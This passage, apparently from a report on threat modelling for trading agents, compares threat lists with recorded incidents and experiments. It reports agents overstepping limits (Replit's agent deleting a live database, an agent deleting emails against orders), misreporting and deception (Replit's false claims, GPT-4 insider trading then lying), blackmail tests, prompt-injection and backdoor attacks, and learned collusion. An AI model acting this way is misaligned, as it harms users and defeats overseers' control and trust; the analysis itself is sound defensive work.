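The last row is the sum of the full-tree estimates for the removed branches and "other". For the middle group, that is 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8. The group gave "other" only 14.0 and assigned most of the missing failures to the causes still listed.

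The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the full tree put 44.1% of failures in the three branches and "other" combined, while those who saw the tree without the three branches put 21.5% in "other". Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other" and the students about 16%. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, despite knowing the subject thoroughly. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

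A second study with students confirmed the main result. It also found that people who saw an incomplete tree thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely.

A list of agent threats can mislead readers in the same way. Someone at the brokerage who reads MAESTRO's 13 ecosystem threats has little reason to notice that collusion is missing, and may also underestimate the firm's total risk. A manager's impression that a list is complete is therefore poor evidence that it is.

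### Whether an "other" category helps

Both shortened trees already had an "other" branch, so adding one to a list of threats is not enough. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people's estimates for that branch are too low. The missing causes may not come to mind, or people may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see. They may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about where causes belong adds to the problem.

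Someone has to search for the causes that don't come to mind. At the brokerage, each person could write down possible failures alone before seeing any published list, and the team could then require a few named examples under "other".

The team can also estimate how much it has missed from the overlap between two people's lists. Suppose the head of trading lists 20 real threats and the compliance officer lists 15, with 10 in common. The compliance officer has found half of the head of trading's threats. If that is also the share of all threats that the officer found, the total is

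$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Together they have listed 25 different threats, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The calculation assumes the two lists are independent. If both people overlook the same kinds of threat, their lists overlap more than independent lists would and the estimate is too low, so the team should treat it as a minimum.

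### What safety engineers overlooked

Checking a hazard analysis against real accidents is a stricter test than checking it against another expert's list. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had overlooked or misjudged a way disaster could happen.

At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers had treated those systems as independent. The brokerage's shared language model is a similar weakness.

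The DC-10 airliner failed in several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At Three Mile Island, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problem, and their responses would have made sense only if their diagnoses had been right.

Safeguards can also change how people behave. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. At the brokerage, a compliance officer might check orders less carefully once the compliance agent has approved them.

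These cases show the kinds of things experts leave out, but we can't use them to calculate what share of hazards experts find. Slovic and colleagues chose cases where something had gone wrong, so the sample omits hazards that engineers anticipated and prevented. The STPA handbook compares STPA with older methods, but comparing two analyses cannot reveal hazards that both missed.

Experts can be as overconfident in their numbers as in their lists. In one study that Slovic and colleagues cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. A 1978 review of the large American reactor study concluded that the study's margins of error were certainly too narrow, but could not determine by how much.

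### Threat models written by language models

Language models can work through checklists without fatigue, which may help with the problem that overwhelmed the students. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) replaced the expert's reference list with two programs deliberately built with known flaws. One was a cloud application with 7 flaws, and the other was an imitation bank with 63, including 10 in an AI customer-support service.

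The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both programs to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which works through a fixed library based on STRIDE, and to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5. ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). ThreMoLIA's best runs found all ten flaws in the AI service, while Microsoft's tool found none of them.

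The 93% is a recall figure, and there is no precision figure because Adamov and colleagues didn't count wrong threats. They reasoned that a threat may be valid even if the program has no matching flaw. They were also testing their own tool, and GPT-5 may have seen descriptions of both programs in training, although the researchers changed the names.

For the bank, the best result came from merging two runs. One covered 54 flaws and the other 52, with 48 in common, so together they covered 58. The merged list missed five flaws, but the overlap method would estimate a total of $54 \times 52 / 48 = 58.5$, which suggests that the list was almost complete. Two runs of one model miss some of the same flaws, so the brokerage shouldn't treat a second run as an independent check.

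The results were weaker for a system built for agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an AI agent buy things using signed records of what its user has authorised. The researchers first listed 48 threats using MAESTRO. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which applies STRIDE with a language model (here GPT-5.3), once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol.

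STRIDE-GPT produced 124 entries, which fully covered 19 of the 48 threats in the researchers' catalogue and partly covered 13. Its recall was 40%, or 67% counting partial matches. Two outside specialists reviewed the 16 missed threats and confirmed that all were valid and distinct. All 124 entries matched something in the catalogue, so the comparison found no wrong threats and none that the researchers had missed.

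The tool did best on a familiar kind of threat, in which someone uses authority that they should not have. It found eight of those nine threats. It found only three of the seven in which the records do not show who was responsible, and six of the ten in which the signed authorisation no longer matches what the user wanted. In one demonstration of such a mismatch, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant tells the user's agent that the purchase needs permission to spend up to $80. The user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80 without anyone having forged a signature or broken into a system.

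Human experts also did better than language models in an earlier comparison. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that used biometric identification. The tools performed poorly overall and were particularly weak at finding the threats that experts found. Differences in prompts mattered about as much as those in the models' reasoning ability.

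Language models can partly reconstruct an attack that isn't described in the material they are given. *GARAGE* (2026) removed all direct information about known attacks on cars from the material supplied to the models and asked them to reconstruct the attacks. The commercial models scored 59 out of 100 on average. They did well on general tactics but poorly on vehicle-specific details, covering only 15% of the steps in which an attacker runs code. Some of their knowledge came from training, so the test doesn't show that they could foresee an entirely new kind of attack.

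Some outputs are too flawed to count as right or wrong. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports answers with no valid STRIDE category, references to nonexistent things, and explanations that contradict the category given. A person checking the output will catch many of these errors, but a smooth, incomplete answer is harder to catch. On the Shostack + Friends blog, Adam Shostack calls one such threat model bad and dated but "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". Part of his objection is that it began with assets and attackers instead of his four questions. That objection is about method and doesn't show that the threat model missed any threats.

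These studies used models weaker than today's best, so current tools may well find more. Better use of the models may also help. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that several models imitating a group workshop could produce more accurate and more complete lists of privacy threats. The brokerage should still consult a model last, as it does the published lists, or nobody may notice what the model's list leaves out, as with the missing branches of the fault tree.

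### From ordinary software to agents

The psychological findings probably apply to threat modelling for agents with little change. The students and mechanics overlooked missing branches even though they were familiar with cars, and few people are as familiar with agents. The large differences between STRIDE teams should also carry over, because the teams had similar training and analysed the same system.

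The recall figures are less transferable. Microsoft's tool found 35 of the 53 conventional flaws in the imitation bank (66%) but none of the ten AI flaws. Someone who had tested it only on ordinary software would have expected it to find six or seven of the AI flaws.

Reference lists for agents are also younger and less stable. Microsoft's list of failures in agents grew from 27 to 34 in about a year, so the original had a recall of at most 79% measured against the later list. Some of the new entries may describe attacks that barely existed when Microsoft wrote the first list, but a firm relying on the first list was still exposed to them.

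The student, bank and payment studies mainly measured how well people and tools find attacks and security flaws, so their results don't show how many accidents a team would foresee, or how often it would think of forty brokerages buying the same share. Recall could be much lower for those failures, because STRIDE does little to prompt people to look for them. A reference list written by experts also contains only what they imagined, so a stricter test has to use failures that have already happened.

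## Scenario lists compared with recorded incidents

Recorded incidents provide this stricter test of a scenario list, but reviewers can easily bias the result without meaning to. Someone who reads about a failure and then looks through a long list of threats will nearly always find an entry that resembles it. Reviewers therefore have to set the rules for what counts as a match before they compare the list with the incidents.

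### Rules for a fair comparison

A scenario counts as a prediction only if its author wrote it before the event. Publishers revise their lists without changing the title, so an entry in the current version may have been added after the incident it seems to predict. Anyone comparing a list with recorded incidents therefore needs a dated copy.

The comparison also has to include the match level, which is how closely a scenario fits an incident. A scenario can match an incident in category, in mechanism, or in both mechanism and consequence. Suppose the brokerage wrote its scenario about Tarn Instruments in January, and one of these incidents happened at another firm in June.

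| Incident in June | Match level |
|---|---|
| An attacker plants a false refund policy in a customer-service agent's memory | Same category (memory poisoning) |
| False posts lead a research agent to record a takeover bid, but an employee notices before the firm trades | Same mechanism |
| False posts lead a firm's agents to buy a small company's shares, and clients lose money when the price falls | Same mechanism and consequence |

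Finally, the comparison has to count incidents that match no scenario (misses) and scenarios that match no incident (unrealised scenarios), as well as the matches. Suppose the brokerage has 30 scenarios and compares them with 50 incidents from the following year.

| Match level required | Incidents matched | Recall | Scenarios matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 46 | 92% | 27 | 90% |
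| Mechanism | 18 | 36% | 9 | 30% |
| Mechanism and consequence | 6 | 12% | 4 | 13% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same list could score either 92% or 12%. Precision measured against incidents is also only a minimum, because a scenario that has not occurred may still happen, or a safeguard may have prevented it.

### Categories that fit almost anything

Matching by category is easy because one incident can fit several categories. Suppose a list has ten categories and an incident has a 30% chance of fitting each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it fits at least one is

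$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

With 17 categories, the chance that an incident matches at least one is 99.8%. A list could therefore match nearly every incident even if the people who wrote it knew very little about what would go wrong.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, maps every entry to OWASP's ten main risks for language models and its ten for agents. The index is useful for finding similar cases, but the mappings don't measure how well OWASP anticipated the incidents. Counting them as successful predictions would always give a recall of 100%, because every entry has a mapping.

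The same problem affects the best evidence for OWASP's categories. In June 2026, OWASP published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the new one ties published software flaws, suppliers' warnings and breach reports to nearly every category of agent risk. This is good evidence that the categories describe real problems, but weaker evidence that anyone predicted them.

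OWASP (2025) designed the categories in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, partly in response to incidents that had already happened, so those incidents can't also count as successful predictions. Incidents could also be double counted, because OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories, and a single attack of this kind could supply evidence for all six.

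The evidence also mixes incidents with hazards. A published flaw shows that an attack is possible, whether or not anyone has carried it out. For example, Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent. Cursor kept a list of commands that its agent could run without asking the user, such as a harmless one that shows the versions of a project. An attacker who tampered with the agent's environment could make those commands run malicious code.

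OWASP's longer list of 17 threats includes unexpected code execution, a category that covers this flaw. None of the three scenarios under that entry involves a list of approved commands that helps the attacker. A firm that had read the entry would have known to worry about malicious code, but might well have adopted a list of approved commands as its safeguard.

### Supply chain attacks and the two versions of OWASP's list

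A supply chain attack reaches a firm by compromising something the firm gets from outside, such as a code library. Two such attacks on agent software are a good test of OWASP's list because OWASP changed the list between them.

The first version of OWASP's list, published in February 2025, contained 15 threats, numbered T1 to T15. The security specialist Kennedy Torkura summarised them in slides that April (Torkura, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Part I*). The list did not include supply chain compromise until version 1.1, published in December 2025, added it as T17. That version also added T16, which covers the protocols that agents use to communicate.

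OWASP deliberately left a supply chain threat out of the first version. The December version still contains a passage, apparently left over from the first, in which OWASP declines to add one because its separate list for language models already has it. OWASP also promises more research on how agents make the problem worse. Five pages later, the table of threats includes the supply chain threat as T17.

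People working on agents were familiar with supply chain attacks before OWASP published its own list, and some had already chosen to include them in a separate list of agent risks. The copy preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, gives January 2025 as the date of the first version and has "Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Attacks" in tenth place. Ken Huang, who designed MAESTRO, was one of the list's editors.

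Help Net Security calls postmark-mcp the first malicious Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that researchers found in real use. MCP is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and the package let agents send email through it. Its first fifteen versions were harmless and earned people's trust. In 2025, the sixteenth added one line of code that sent data to the attacker.

The second attack, in March 2026, involved LiteLLM, a library that many agent frameworks use to communicate with language models. Attackers stole the password-like token that its developers used to publish new versions. They got it through a compromised setup for Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. They then published two versions of LiteLLM containing a backdoor, which were available for three hours. People and automated systems downloaded the library nearly 47,000 times in that time, though a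 download doesn't necessarily mean the attackers gained anything.

The table shows how OWASP's agent list does on these attacks and two other cases.

| Event | Version 1.0 (February 2025) | Version 1.1 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database (July 2025) | Category | Written after the event |
| postmark-mcp (2025) | Miss | Written after the event |
| Flaw in Cursor (2026) | Category | Category |
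| LiteLLM (March 2026) | Miss | Mechanism |

The result for LiteLLM is the best of these. The attack involved both compromised libraries and a poisoned build environment (the systems that turn code into a finished product), and OWASP's description of T17, written three months earlier, mentions both.

The misses in the first version are less clear-cut. OWASP advised firms to read its language-model list too, and that list warned about compromised libraries and plugins. OWASP therefore foresaw the attacks, at least by category, but a firm using only the agent list would not have looked for them. The second point matters more to a small team with an afternoon to spare.

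Even the match with LiteLLM deserves only modest credit. The backdoor was ordinary malicious code and didn't depend on an agent making a bad decision. Supply chain attacks on ordinary software had been common for years, so someone who knew nothing about agents could have predicted another one. A fair comparison would also score a simple baseline, such as "whatever happened to ordinary software last year will happen to agents", and measure how much the scenario list improves on it.

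A more useful scenario would have led to a specific safeguard, such as waiting a day before installing any update. With that rule, the brokerage would have avoided both bad versions of LiteLLM. The rule would have stopped postmark-mcp only if someone had found the extra line within a day.

Accounts of the attack also disagree about who carried it out. Help Net Security attributes it to hackerbot-claw, an automated attack program that needed no human direction after its launch. Other security researchers blamed a criminal group called TeamPCP. Someone sorting incidents would classify the attack as the work of an AI agent under the first account and as an ordinary crime under the second, so it would seem to confirm a scenario about autonomous attackers only if they relied on the first.

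### Scenarios that restate earlier work

Version 1.1 of the threat list contains 66 short scenarios, at least five of which come from earlier events or well-known stories.

Both scenarios under T17 are past incidents. In one, an attacker added a prompt to Amazon's Q programming assistant that told it to wipe users' systems. Amazon unknowingly published the altered version, but the prompt didn't work as intended. In the other, Replit's agent deleted a database.

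Three more scenarios come under T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviour. One, in which an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), restates a 2023 test of GPT-4. Another, in which a military drone turns on its operator, restates a 2023 story that the US Air Force officer who told it later described as a thought experiment. OWASP includes the drone scenario with the word "reportedly".

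The last of the three is an agent that obtains confidential information about a merger and trades on it illegally. This closely resembles an experiment that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2023. Its researchers had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio and pressured it to improve its results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often bought the shares, despite a warning that the company disapproved of insider trading. When it did, it usually gave its manager a different reason for the purchase.

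Including such cases is sensible because a mechanism that has worked once may work again. The brokerage would learn something from all three under T7, except perhaps the drone. But they don't count as predictions of the events they describe. The insider-trading scenario would count as a correct prediction only if a real firm's agent later did the same thing. Someone scoring the list should therefore start with at most 61 scenarios, then check whether any of those also have a published source.

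### Accidents and agents that ignored instructions

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs programs for people who may not know how to code. In July 2025, with no attacker involved, the agent deleted a customer's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also invented thousands of records and wrongly told the customer that the deletion could not be reversed.

OWASP files this incident under supply chain compromise, although nobody had tampered with any component. OWASP itself says that the agent had direct access to the live system, which Replit had not separated properly from the test system, and that nothing checked the agent's commands. The case fits better under T7, which covers agents that do harm by misinterpreting their goals, so the table above gives version 1.0 a match by category.

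Microsoft's April 2025 list came closer with its example of an agent that clears a nearly full database to make room for new entries. The consequence is the same as at Replit, but the cause is different. None of the three match levels covers this combination, so the example counts only as a match by category. It could still have been more useful than a closer match, because keeping the agent away from live data would prevent both accidents.

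Two people gave first-hand accounts of similar problems in February 2026. One of them, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had asked an agent to suggest which emails she could delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them without approval and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to end the process. She believed the agent lost her instruction to wait when it had to condense its memory because her inbox was so large.

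In OWASP's scenario about an agent's limited memory, an attacker spreads requests over several sessions so that the agent fails to recognise them as an attempt to gain access. Yue's agent forgot something important although no attacker was involved. A team that had rewritten OWASP's scenario with an honest error in place of the attack, as the brokerage did for the false post, might have predicted her accident quite closely.

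The other account came from Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. After he rejected code that an agent had submitted, the agent looked up information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. It is unclear how far the agent's owner had encouraged this behaviour.

The case resembles Anthropic's blackmail test, published eight months earlier, in which agents used personal information against someone who stood in their way, although this agent attacked Shambaugh publicly rather than threatening him in private. The resemblance suggests that a contrived experiment can sometimes anticipate real behaviour better than a general list of threats.

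These accidents show that an agent can disregard a clear instruction in ordinary use, which is an early step in many scenarios about losing control of AI. None of the accidents was a catastrophe, and none shows that those scenarios will come true.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI systems automate AI research and, in one of its two endings, take control from humanity. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers for many of the steps, which makes it unusually easy to check.

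In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the part of the story set in 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the story. At that rate, 12 months of change in the story would take about 18 months. The project also judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on track.

This is a respectable result for such a specific story, and the writers deserve credit for publishing a figure that shows their predicted pace was too fast. But they graded their own work, and it takes judgement to decide whether a prediction without a number is "on track". They also mostly graded predictions about how capable AI had become and how people were using it. The story's threat model, in which AI systems deceive the company that built them and later act against it, comes mainly in the years after 2025. Trusting the ending more because the opening was roughly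 right assumes that someone who is good at forecasting AI's abilities is also good at forecasting its failures.

Still, *AI 2027* makes dated predictions that people can check, and most threat lists don't. If OWASP attached a date and a rough frequency to even ten of its 66 scenarios, people could check those too.

### Experts' votes compared with incident records

OWASP has run one large comparison of its own. In August 2026, it published a new edition of its ten main risks for applications that use language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that this list covers models used as components of software, while the agent list covers models that act. Some risks, such as giving a model too much power to act, appear in both.

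Practitioners had always ranked the risks by voting. This time, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, 6,639 of them had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. Votes then made up three-quarters of each risk's final score and incidents one-quarter. OWASP kept the weight on incidents low so that one unusual year could not outweigh the practitioners' votes.

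| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

The vote and the records differed most on misinformation, which here means false or unsupported output that people or programs rely on. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top by number of incidents. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a serious but nonexistent flaw, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If an agent can change live systems, the same kind of mistake can do far more damage.

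This finding matters most for threat modelling because misinformation usually needs no attacker. Many threat lists, including OWASP's list for agents, focus on attacks, and the people who voted probably do too. Such a group would tend to underrate scenarios like the brokerage's, in which an old article has its date cropped out.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten if ranked by incidents alone.

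The vote and the records agreed on excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. In an announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, which supports the project, calls it the risk where they agree most clearly. It ranked sixth in 2025 and has since risen, but practitioners may have been right at the time, because fewer systems could fail in this way. ReversingLabs quotes a security engineer who points out that most applications were simple chat tools when the list began, whereas agents were normal by 2026.

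The final order can't have come from simply averaging the positions. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so its weighted average would be at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5.$$

The two measures agree closely on sensitive information disclosure, which suggests that it was second on both. In that case, its average position would be 2, and ranking by average position would have put it first. OWASP must then have used something more detailed than positions, such as the size of each vote, or made an adjustment. Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because OWASP believes good defences explain its low count.

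### Whether good defences explain the low count

OWASP says "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" because security teams work hard to stop prompt injection. The logic is sound, since when a phone call stops invoice fraud, the fraud doesn't appear in the firm's records either.

The difficulty is that the explanation could fit any number. A high count would show that prompt injection is dangerous, and a low count would show that people are successfully resisting a danger. To test it, someone would need to know how many attacks people attempted:

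$$\text{incidents} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share that succeed}.$$

Ten incidents could result from a thousand attempts with a 1% success rate or from 20 attempts with a 50% success rate. Only the first case supports OWASP's explanation. Large suppliers could help settle the question by publishing how many attacks their filters block, although filters miss some attacks and block some harmless text.

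The evidence doesn't support this explanation well. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, at least one attack fully succeeded in 19 of 22 threat snapshots. Models themselves remain easy to manipulate, though defences outside the model, such as strict permissions, may still prevent much of the harm.

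Sensitive information disclosure is also a problem for OWASP's explanation that strong defences keep a risk's incident count low. Firms have spent heavily on protecting personal data for decades, yet this risk has many recorded incidents, in line with its high place in the vote. OWASP needs to explain why strong defences would lower the count for one risk but not for the other.

The way people label incidents may explain more. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while several of the other categories describe its results. Suppose text hidden in a web page makes an assistant send out its user's files. One person might file the case under prompt injection, another under sensitive information disclosure and a third under excessive agency. If the victim reports only that files leaked, a classifier can't identify the cause. OWASP also set aside 1,075 records that had too little detail, many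 of which probably didn't explain how the attack worked.

Help Net Security's summary of OWASP's June report on agents describes prompt injection as the technique common to most of the incidents. Two months later, OWASP's count for language models ranked it outside the top ten. The reports cover different systems and use different records, which could explain some of the gap. But it would be surprising if defences against it worked so much better in one collection than in the other. It seems more likely that prompt injection is often recorded under another name.

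A firm can act before settling which explanation is correct, because both are reasons to keep defending against prompt injection and neither justifies neglecting misinformation.

### What gets into an incident database

The number of incidents in a database depends on more than how often things go wrong. Someone has to notice the failure, decide to report it, and describe it well enough for the database's editors to include it:

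$$\text{recorded} = \text{events} \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{reported}) \times P(\text{included}).$$

Suppose that coding agents cause 100 failures in a year and trading agents cause 400. Programmers notice 80% of the coding failures and report half of those, and the incident database's editors include 90% of the reports, which adds 36 entries. Brokerages notice only 30% of the trading failures, because small losses look like bad luck, and report 5% of those to avoid alarming their clients. The editors include half of these reports, which adds three entries. Anyone ranking the risks by number of entries would put coding agents first, with twelve times as many entries, although trading agents failed four times as often.

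The June report contains signs of this bias. OWASP tracked 53 agent projects with public code, and 28 of them were coding agents. The projects with the most security warnings were:

- n8n, a tool for automating office tasks (57);
- Claude Code, a coding agent (22);
- AutoGPT, a general agent (15);
- Dify, a tool for building AI applications (13);
- Roo-Code, another coding agent (11).

According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, the number of warnings about a project seems to depend on how many people use it and how active its community is, as well as on how much the agent can do by itself. Many people look for flaws in a popular project with public code, while nobody may be checking a private trading agent. n8n is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous of the five.

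Editors also choose what to include. OWASP describes its summary for the second quarter of 2026 as six "selected cases", so it was not meant as a count. In May 2026, a contributor using the name ppcvote (2026, *ASI Tracker*) proposed adding three incidents involving agents that handle cryptocurrency. The contributor said that every existing entry in OWASP's tracker concerned programming tools or general-purpose agents, and that none concerned an agent that makes such transactions by itself. This is one person's description of the tracker, but a gap like this is likely when most contributors are programmers.

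Vulnerability databases list software flaws whether or not anyone has used them to cause harm, so many of the 7,714 records that people call "incidents" are probably hazards. These databases are also poorly suited to recording failures that have no flaw to fix, such as when a model treats a false rumour as true. Databases of AI harms can include such failures, but they often depend on news reports, which are more likely to cover large or strange events than a £1,000 loss.

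These biases affect both the recorded incidents and the scenario lists compared with them. A list of threats to coding agents will seem to have excellent recall partly because so many recorded incidents involve coding agents. A list focused on markets would seem full of false alarms because few of its scenarios would match a recorded incident. The writers of both kinds of list also read the incident databases, so their next versions will focus even more on whatever people report most.

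New laws will improve the records in some industries but make them harder to compare over time. The EU requires financial firms to report a major incident within four hours. Developers of the most advanced models have 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. When firms begin to report under these laws, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if agents fail no more often than before.

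The brokerage can keep a better record of its own agents than any public database. It could log every order that the compliance agent rejects, every note that someone corrects and every time an employee stops an agent, along with the date and the scenario that best matches the event, if any. Near misses would probably far outnumber losses, so the firm could begin to measure the recall of its scenario list within months instead of waiting for a serious loss.

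## Collusion and manipulation by trading agents in experiments

Collusion between trading agents is hard to detect in real markets. Colluding competitors earn more than they would by competing, whether or not they have an agreement, but each of their orders may look normal by itself. A firm can't tell from its own agents' log whether other firms' agents are colluding, and outsiders rarely know which traders use which algorithms. Researchers have therefore built simulated markets, where they control the agents and can calculate what competition would have produced.

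### How agents can learn to keep prices high

Suppose two bakeries each let an agent set the price of a loaf at either £2 or £3 every morning. The table shows a bakery's daily profit.

| | Rival charges £3 | Rival charges £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery charges £3 | £100 | £20 |
| Bakery charges £2 | £130 | £60 |

On any one day, charging £2 earns an agent more than charging £3, whatever its rival charges. Two agents that maximised only that day's profit would both charge £2 and earn £60. Both would earn more at £3, but either could then gain £30 by undercutting the other. High prices can last only if an agent that cuts its price earns less later as a result.

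Many of the experiments use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each combination of a situation and an action. Here the situation is the pair of prices that the bakeries charged yesterday. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. At the end of the day, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

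$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is today's profit, $s'$ is the new situation, and the last term is the most the agent expects to earn from there. The number $\delta$, slightly below 1, makes later profit count a little less than today's. The number $\alpha$ is the weight given to new experience. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries another at random, though less often over time.

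The formula contains no term for the rival's profit or for an agreement, yet an agent using it can learn that price cuts don't pay. Suppose both agents have come to charge £3 after a day when their prices matched and £2 after a day when they differed. With $\delta = 0.95$, charging £3 every day is worth $100/(1-0.95) = £2{,}000$. An agent that cuts its price earns £130 today and £60 tomorrow, and then both return to £3. That is worth

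$$130 + 0.95 \times 60 + 0.95^2 \times 2{,}000 = £1{,}992,$$

which is slightly less. The agent's entry for a price cut might still stand at £2,030, perhaps because the rival didn't respond to cuts early on. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each further cut closes a tenth of the gap to £1,992. If the other entries are already accurate, the entry falls below £2,000 after 15 cuts, and the agent settles on £3.

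The rival doesn't need to plan a punishment, because on a day when the first bakery charges £2, the rival earns £60 by charging £2 and only £20 by charging £3. In an experiment both agents learn at once, so each faces a rival whose behaviour keeps changing, and high prices are not guaranteed.

### The first well-known result

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that agents can get there from scratch. Two Q-learning agents chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round, so each had a table of $15 \times 15 \times 15 = 3{,}375$ entries. Each firm's share of customers was

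$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

The cheaper firm attracts more customers but not all of them. The 1 represents people who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. Competing firms would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

The researchers measured collusion with a profit index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

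where $\bar{\pi}$ is the agents' average profit, $\pi^N$ is the profit under competition and $\pi^M$ is the profit under monopoly. The index is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If the bakeries averaged £80 a day, it would be $(80-60)/(100-60) = 0.5$. Calvano and colleagues' agents typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

A high index alone doesn't show why prices are high. To find out, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its own price in response, and both then returned to their earlier prices over several rounds. The agent that cut first usually ended up worse off. Agents that had just got stuck at a high price would not have responded this way.

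### Two routes to collusion between traders

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied the question in a simulated financial market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, describes their results. The market had a market maker, traders who buy and sell at random, long-term investors who pay little attention to news, and speculators who receive information about what an asset is worth. Q-learning agents played the speculators.

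Speculators in this market collude by trading cautiously. When they learn that a share is too cheap, each wants to buy a lot of it, but their purchases push up the price and reduce one another's profit. A cartel would trade less aggressively and earn more in the long run. Goldstein told Rogelberg (2025, *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*) that the agents' code contained nothing about collusion and that the agents were not communicating.

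The agents earned profits above the competitive level when the market had little random trading and when it had a lot, but not in between. The mechanism was different in each of the two cases.

When there was little noise from random trading, the agents learned a price-trigger strategy. Each traded cautiously while the price stayed within a certain range. If one traded aggressively, the price crossed a threshold and the others began trading aggressively too, which made the deviation unprofitable. The strategy stops working as noise increases, probably because random trades also move the price, making it harder to tell whether an agent has deviated.

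With a lot of noise, the cause was biased learning. Suppose an aggressive order earns 10 on average, with large swings, while a cautious one reliably earns 8. Leaving later profits aside, accurate entries would be 10 and 8. A single loss of 100 changes the first entry to

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -1.$$

The agent now prefers cautious orders, and it can discover its mistake only by trying an aggressive one again, which it does less and less often. But if a lucky win makes aggressive orders look too good, the agent keeps placing them and soon learns what they really earn on average. The agents therefore become too cautious over time. Goldstein calls this route "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence".

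Each agent would gain by trading more aggressively while the others stayed cautious, but they all profit when they make the same mistake. Other investors lose either way, because the market becomes less liquid and prices reflect less information. The brokerage's clients could pay slightly more for every trade in such a market, and the firm's order log would contain nothing unusual.

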